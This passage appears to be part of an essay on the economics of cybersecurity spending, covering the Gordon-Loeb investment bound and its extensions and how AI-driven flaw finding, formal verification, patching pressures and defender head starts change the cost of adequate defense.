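A defender also needs to decide when to stop spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, compared each extra dollar of protection with the loss it prevents. Suppose a breach would cost L (now an amount of money) and happens with probability v (now a probability) if the firm adds no protection, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z, v), and the firm picks the z that minimizes

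S(z, v)L + z.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $1 million, and spending $250,000 would halve the risk, $500,000 would cut it to a third, and $750,000 to a quarter. The firm should stop at $250,000, because the next $250,000 would reduce its expected loss by only about $167,000.

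*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the bound to any protection where each additional dollar lowers the logarithm of the breach probability by less than the one before. Independent layers meet this condition if the firm buys the most cost-effective ones first, which connects the bound to Lohn's model.

Suppose the same firm can buy layers for $50,000 each, and each lets through 43% of the attacks that reach it. The firm should buy three for $150,000, which leaves an expected loss of about $80,000. A fourth would save less than it cost. If attacks become a thousand times more numerous and each does its damage separately, the expected loss without protection rises from $1 million to $1 billion. The firm should then buy twelve layers for $600,000, which leaves an expected loss of about $40,000. The best amount to spend rises fourfold but falls from 15% to 0.06%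 of the expected loss without protection.

The 37% bound holds only if the returns to spending fall fast enough. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by Willemson, gives cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but where the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical condition about smoothness, it comes close to 100%. In these cases, each dollar buys almost as much safety as the last until the threat is nearly gone. If $950,000 would remove an expected loss of $1 million, and half that amount would remove only half the loss, the firm should pay the full $950,000. The bound can fit a border wall even less well, since half a wall may be worth almost nothing.

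Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm faces the same attack whatever it does. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) let the attacker choose how many attempts to make. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender 10 units and gains the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 and succeeds 75% of the time if the defender does nothing. In the Gordon-Loeb model, the defender should spend about 1.7 units against a single attempt. Against an attacker who can keep trying, the defender should spend about 6.9, which is just enough to make even the first attempt unprofitable.

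Firms also tend to ignore the harm that a breach does to others. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of the model that counts this harm. If a breach would cost a firm $1 million and everyone else $3 million, the 37% bound applies to $4 million, so the best amount for the firm to spend from society's point of view could be as much as $1.48 million, which is more than the firm itself would lose. Lelarge found that firms in a network spend less than is best for the whole network, because some of the benefit goes to their neighbors. A group of 99 peaceful allies could underspend for the same reason, even if each one budgets sensibly for itself.

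Gordon and Loeb found that, for one of their two families of breach-probability functions, highly vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that a firm should spend nothing on it. But they assumed that the firm cares only about its average losses, so they excluded catastrophic losses. A group that could lose its whole share in one breach has good reason to spend more than is optimal in their model.

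## Whether AI makes adequate defense cheaper or more expensive

The best amount to spend on security depends on what attacks and repairs cost, and AI is making both cheaper. An AI system that can find a flaw in a program can help the developer fix the flaw or a criminal exploit it.

The world still spends far less on computer security than on its militaries. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that the world would spend $213 billion on computer security in 2025. Gartner expected $240 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is about 0.18% of world output, or a fourteenth of world military spending. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. IBM's figure for 2025 was lower, at $4.44 million.

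Suppose AI made peaceful groups spend ten times as much on computer security, while raiders spent no more. Over the course of a thousandfold expansion, the extra spending would lower a 99:1 ratio of peaceful to raider resources only to about 88:1. So security spending alone is unlikely to reduce peaceful groups' share much. Successful attacks could reduce it far more, and so could leaving useful AI switched off because it is too dangerous to run.

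Unlike with drones, nobody can calculate a reliable cost-exchange ratio for hacking. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of what an attack costs vary by a factor of a million. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, considered how AI would affect each, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI favors.

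### Finding flaws before attackers do

Developers miss flaws partly because skilled people have little time to look for them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser during two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

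In April, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic gave makers of important software early access through a new program, Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to everyone. About fifty organizations used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, or about 200 each, according to Hill's *Claude found 10,000 critical bugs in a month*.

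The searches are cheap. The website State of AI reports that one search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. At that price, a search pays for itself if it has at least a 1-in-244 chance of preventing an average breach.

Writing the repairs needn't cost much either. If each of the 10,000 flaws took an engineer two days to fix, the repairs would take 80 person-years, or about $16 million at $200,000 a year. But Hill reports that patching is now harder than finding the flaws. Even with enough money, it takes time to get engineers who know a program well enough to change it safely, and every user must then install the new version. Flaws are easiest to deal with before they reach users. According to Murphy and Stone, Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and got it fixed before release.

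Some security researchers think the totals are exaggerated. State of AI describes a search of the public database of software flaws that found only 40 entries possibly from Glasswing, 28 of them in Firefox. Developers often wait to publish a flaw until they have fixed it, so the low count might partly reflect slow repairs. More worryingly, the security firm Aisle found similar flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone can use. If that result is right, attackers could have found many of the flaws too.

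### Proving that flaws are absent

Even a long search for software flaws can miss some. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every allowed input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The method used to be too slow for most software. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the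 ones a fuzz test tries.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests, about two for each library. They show that the test programs will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. This is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer.

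The guarantee still falls far short of showing that a library is secure. It covers only the parts of each library that the tests run, and it depends on a particular model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip, a type that few ordinary computers use. It also doesn't show that the program does the right thing. For example, a password checker that accepted every password could pass because it would never crash.

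Other groups are extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86 chips, which most desktop computers and servers use. The proof covers the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

The labor savings can be very large. Theorem used AI to produce verified translations of 1,276 statements from a textbook on program proofs into another proof language. People spent about two days on work estimated to take 2.75 person-years by hand, a speedup of about 350 times. At that rate, the human work on seL4 would have taken about three weeks. But a textbook is easier than an operating system, and the estimate leaves out the cost of running the AI.

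*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that proofs suit AI especially well because a model's mistakes do little harm. The checker rejects a wrong proof, and the model tries again. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the Anthropic project. No person could read that much, but no one has to because the checker verifies it.

Tolmach and Klaus (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked an AI model to formalize one of the company's programs and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call the bugs real and the result good news, but say it doesn't show that the program is correct. A proof applies only to the mathematical model of the program and the stated requirements, and either can be wrong. As proofs get cheaper, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and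 writing good requirements for it.

A flaw can also be in a part of the software that the proof doesn't cover. The security firm Symbolic Software (2026) criticized the makers of a verified cryptographic library that had produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. The makers correctly attributed the bug to that component, but users' data was still corrupted.

Old software may be the hardest to protect. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that many organizations still use languages such as COBOL, which may lack the mathematical definitions that a proof needs. Organizations could replace old programs with new, verified ones. The blogger kirancodes describes how ten AI agents built a compression library and proved properties of it without human help, but new code protects only those who switch to it.

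If these obstacles shrink, proofs could lower the defense burden a lot, since the work they require doesn't depend on the number of attacks. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* therefore argues that defenders should prove that a program has no flaws instead of racing to repair them. Developers would still have to update the proof whenever they changed the program.

### Organizations that repair late

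Murphy and Stone argue that most companies won't benefit from these advances soon. They contrast "leading-edge" organizations such as Google, which have large security teams, with "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software and install updates slowly. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

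Many of these companies have been safe so far because attacking them wasn't worth an expert's time. Suppose an attempt on a small firm brings in $500 on average. If an attempt takes $5,000 worth of skilled labor, nobody will make it. If AI lowers the cost to $50, every such firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defenses are no worse. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people attack and to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of prison.

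AI also makes it more dangerous to install updates slowly. When a developer releases an update, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Murphy and Stone cite research showing that experts needed about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. A company that installed every update within two weeks would usually have been safe from attackers who started when the update came out. If AI cuts that time to one day, the same company could be exposed for thirteen days per update.

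A known flaw can stay open even after a fix exists, as one did at the credit bureau Equifax. On March 6, 2017, the developers of a program Equifax used announced a serious flaw. Equifax began installing the fix but missed one old web application. Attackers got in on May 13 and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed them at the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended a complete inventory of equipment and automatic patching, but Equifax had done neither.

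AI could have helped Equifax find the forgotten application, and it may make automatic patching safer. Small firms can also rent software from large companies that patch it for them. Murphy and Stone expect such help to be limited at first, because companies tend to invest in security only after a damaging attack. If they're right, organizations that lag in security will suffer heavy losses before they catch up, even if defense eventually gets cheaper.

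### What hurried repairs cost

Organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, but repairing everything at once can also cause failures. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw no sign of an attack or of a link between the outages. However, the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found.

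Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If each repair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, an organization that installs 100 a year has about a 10% chance of at least one outage. With 1,000 repairs a year, the chance is 63%. Testing each repair for longer would lower the risk but give attackers more time to use the flaw it fixes.

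AI may have contributed little to the November outages. Microsoft said its outage didn't stem from AI, and Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment in old systems. If Whittaker is right, adequate defense would still be expensive, because the organizations with the oldest systems are the least able to make many quick repairs safely.

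Weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, may be more expensive to fix. In December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research after their AI systems found such weaknesses. The companies said in a joint statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. If a widely used method does fail, every program that relies on it has to switch to another, even if its code has been proven to follow the method correctly.

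### Why more capable AI can need more protection

A company that uses AI must also protect it, because attackers can use the AI to break in. Choi models a company that runs α units of AI, each with capability θ, and spends d on protecting them. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), a contest success function with decisiveness 1. A breach costs λαθ, where λ measures how much damage an intruder can do. The loss rises with θ because companies tend to give more capable systems more data and more authority to act.

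The firm wants to minimize its expected loss plus its spending on protection:

λθα²/(α + d) + d.

It should keep buying protection until one more unit would reduce its expected loss by exactly one unit. This happens when λθα²/(α + d)² = 1, which gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

If λθ is 4, the firm should buy one unit of protection per unit of AI, and the chance of a breach is 1/2. If λθ rises to 9, it should buy two units, and the chance falls to 1/3. Although breaches become rarer, each does more damage, so the total of protection and expected losses rises from 3 to 5 units per unit of AI. If λθ is 1 or less, protection isn't worth buying.

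The burden can become so heavy that the firm uses less AI when AI improves. In the full model, if λθ is above 1, the most profitable amount is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

where μ measures how well the firm is organized to use AI. Suppose μ is 5 and λ is 4. When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm cuts its use of AI from 3 units to 2, and it returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. Without the risk of breaches, it would use 9 units at a capability of 4.

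This matters for shares because a raider may have less to lose from a breach. An otherwise identical group with a λ of 1 would use 6 units of AI at a capability of 4, three times as many as the cautious firm. The cautious firm would grow more slowly, partly because it spends on security and partly because it uses less AI.

The effect disappears if a company gives each AI system only the access it needs, so that a more capable system can't do more damage. Many companies don't do this. Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. The model assumes that better AI gets more access, which the survey doesn't establish, and the model's units aren't dollars. Still, stricter access rules could help a company more than a larger security budget, because they reduce the need for protection and let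 the company use more AI.

### When attackers learn to beat the tools

Attackers can also use AI to weaken the defender's tools. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker's AI as both strengthening attacks, whether or not the target has any defenses, and making the target's defensive AI less effective. For example, if a company gets good at detecting intruders, attackers will invest in avoiding detection.

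Suppose an attack on a company without defensive AI succeeds 20% of the time. In Bono's formula, one unit of defensive AI that works well can cut this to 11%. If attackers then halve the defensive AI's effectiveness, the chance rises to 14%, and if they also double the strength of their attacks, it rises to 25%. That is higher than the 20% before either side had AI, but without defensive AI the chance would be 33%. To get back to 11%, the company would need six times as much defensive AI, even if the attackers didn't respond again.

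The defender's early advantage can also shrink as the defender spends more. Bono compares how much one more unit of attack raises the chance of a breach with how much one more unit of defense lowers it. With one choice of values, an extra unit of defense at first has twice the effect of an extra unit of attack. The effects are equal once the defender has bought half a unit of defense, and after a full unit, an extra unit of attack has 1.5 times the effect of an extra unit of defense.

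Half of this change comes from ordinary diminishing returns, and the other half comes from attackers having more to gain by undermining a larger defense. Spending more still makes the defender safer against any given level of attack.

The arms race Bono describes also settles down under fairly general conditions, with both sides reaching spending levels that don't depend on where they started. Those levels may be high, but they don't keep rising. The main uncertainty is whether new AI models keep changing the conditions before the race can settle.

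Defenders can do much better by sharing what they learn. If a company divides its defensive AI evenly among 100 separate systems, each gets only a hundredth of it. But Bono finds that if a warning from one system helps protect all the others, the attacker gains nothing from having more systems to attack. Companies have too little reason to share warnings with each other. Bono also argues, without deriving it from the model, that they may spend too much on private defenses that only divert attackers to other companies.

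If an attacker corrupted a supplier's software and reached its customers through a routine update, sharing warnings would help only once the attacker tried to use that access.

### Technologies that mostly help defenders

Vitalik Buterin thinks people should speed up technologies that favor defense. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that such technologies make people safer without requiring a powerful authority to protect them. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralized. In his reply to the AI takeover scenario, he also predicted that computer security will eventually favor defenders strongly.

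It is often hard to speed up defense alone. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI can usually serve both attack and defense, and that attacks often take less coordination. A tool that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders, but a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind is much more useful to its owner than to an attacker. Buterin's advice therefore fits such proofs better than it fits tools that find flaws.

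It also fits protection against disease, since an air filter can't infect anyone. Some of these defenses are cheap. MacNaughton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that doubling the ventilation in an American office would cost less than $40 per person per year. At $40 each, doing this for 340 million people would cost about $14 billion a year, or 0.04% of American output. A reusable respirator costs about $30 in shops, so one for each American would cost about $10 billion, or $1 billion a year if they lasted ten years. The US government's program for monitoring germs in wastewater has cost about $125 million a year.

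The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 did $16 trillion in damage to the United States, about half of it in lost output. If a pandemic like that came once a century, the expected damage would be $160 billion a year. The three defenses together would cost about $15 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented a tenth of the damage.

That is a good bargain even before AI makes germs easier to design, and the same filter works against many different germs. But homes and schools may be harder to ventilate than offices, respirators help only if people wear them, and wastewater is tested mostly for known germs. Biological defense is also more expensive to expand than software defense, because each building needs its own ventilation system, while a developer can copy a repair to a million computers for almost nothing.

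### Who gets the best models, and who pays

Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more may depend on who gets the best model first. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the project began with more than 40 companies and $100 million in usage credits for the model. A leaked Anthropic draft had warned that coming models would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

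In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that more customers could have the successor model scan their code. Customers receive its findings but can't use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This keeps the model away from attackers, though a stolen list of unfixed flaws would be nearly as useful to them.

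A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before it ends. If attackers get an equally good model six months later, a company that repairs its systems in one month finishes five months early, but one that takes a year is exposed for six months, and the published repairs may show attackers where to look. Aisle's results suggest that the head start may already be gone for some kinds of flaw.

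Defenders would need fewer head starts if software ran out of flaws. But a stronger model may find flaws that every earlier model missed, so the search may restart with each new model. AI also helps people write more software, which adds flaws. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race between attackers and defenders. In it, a defender that removes a dangerous capability from a system is protected from that danger however good attackers become, while one that relies on detecting attacks must keep improving as fast as attackers do.

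The people who can prevent an attack often don't bear its cost. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread through computers missing an available update, did more than $4 billion of damage, about 16,000 times the roughly $250,000 its makers earned in ransom. Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million to the people whose records it lost, or about $2.60 per person.

The same problem affects open-source software, which companies everywhere use but few pay to maintain. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund to secure it. Together with the earlier $100 million in credits, the fund equals about 0.06% of what the world spent on computer security in 2025. A large peaceful group could pay for much more of this work with a small share of its resources.
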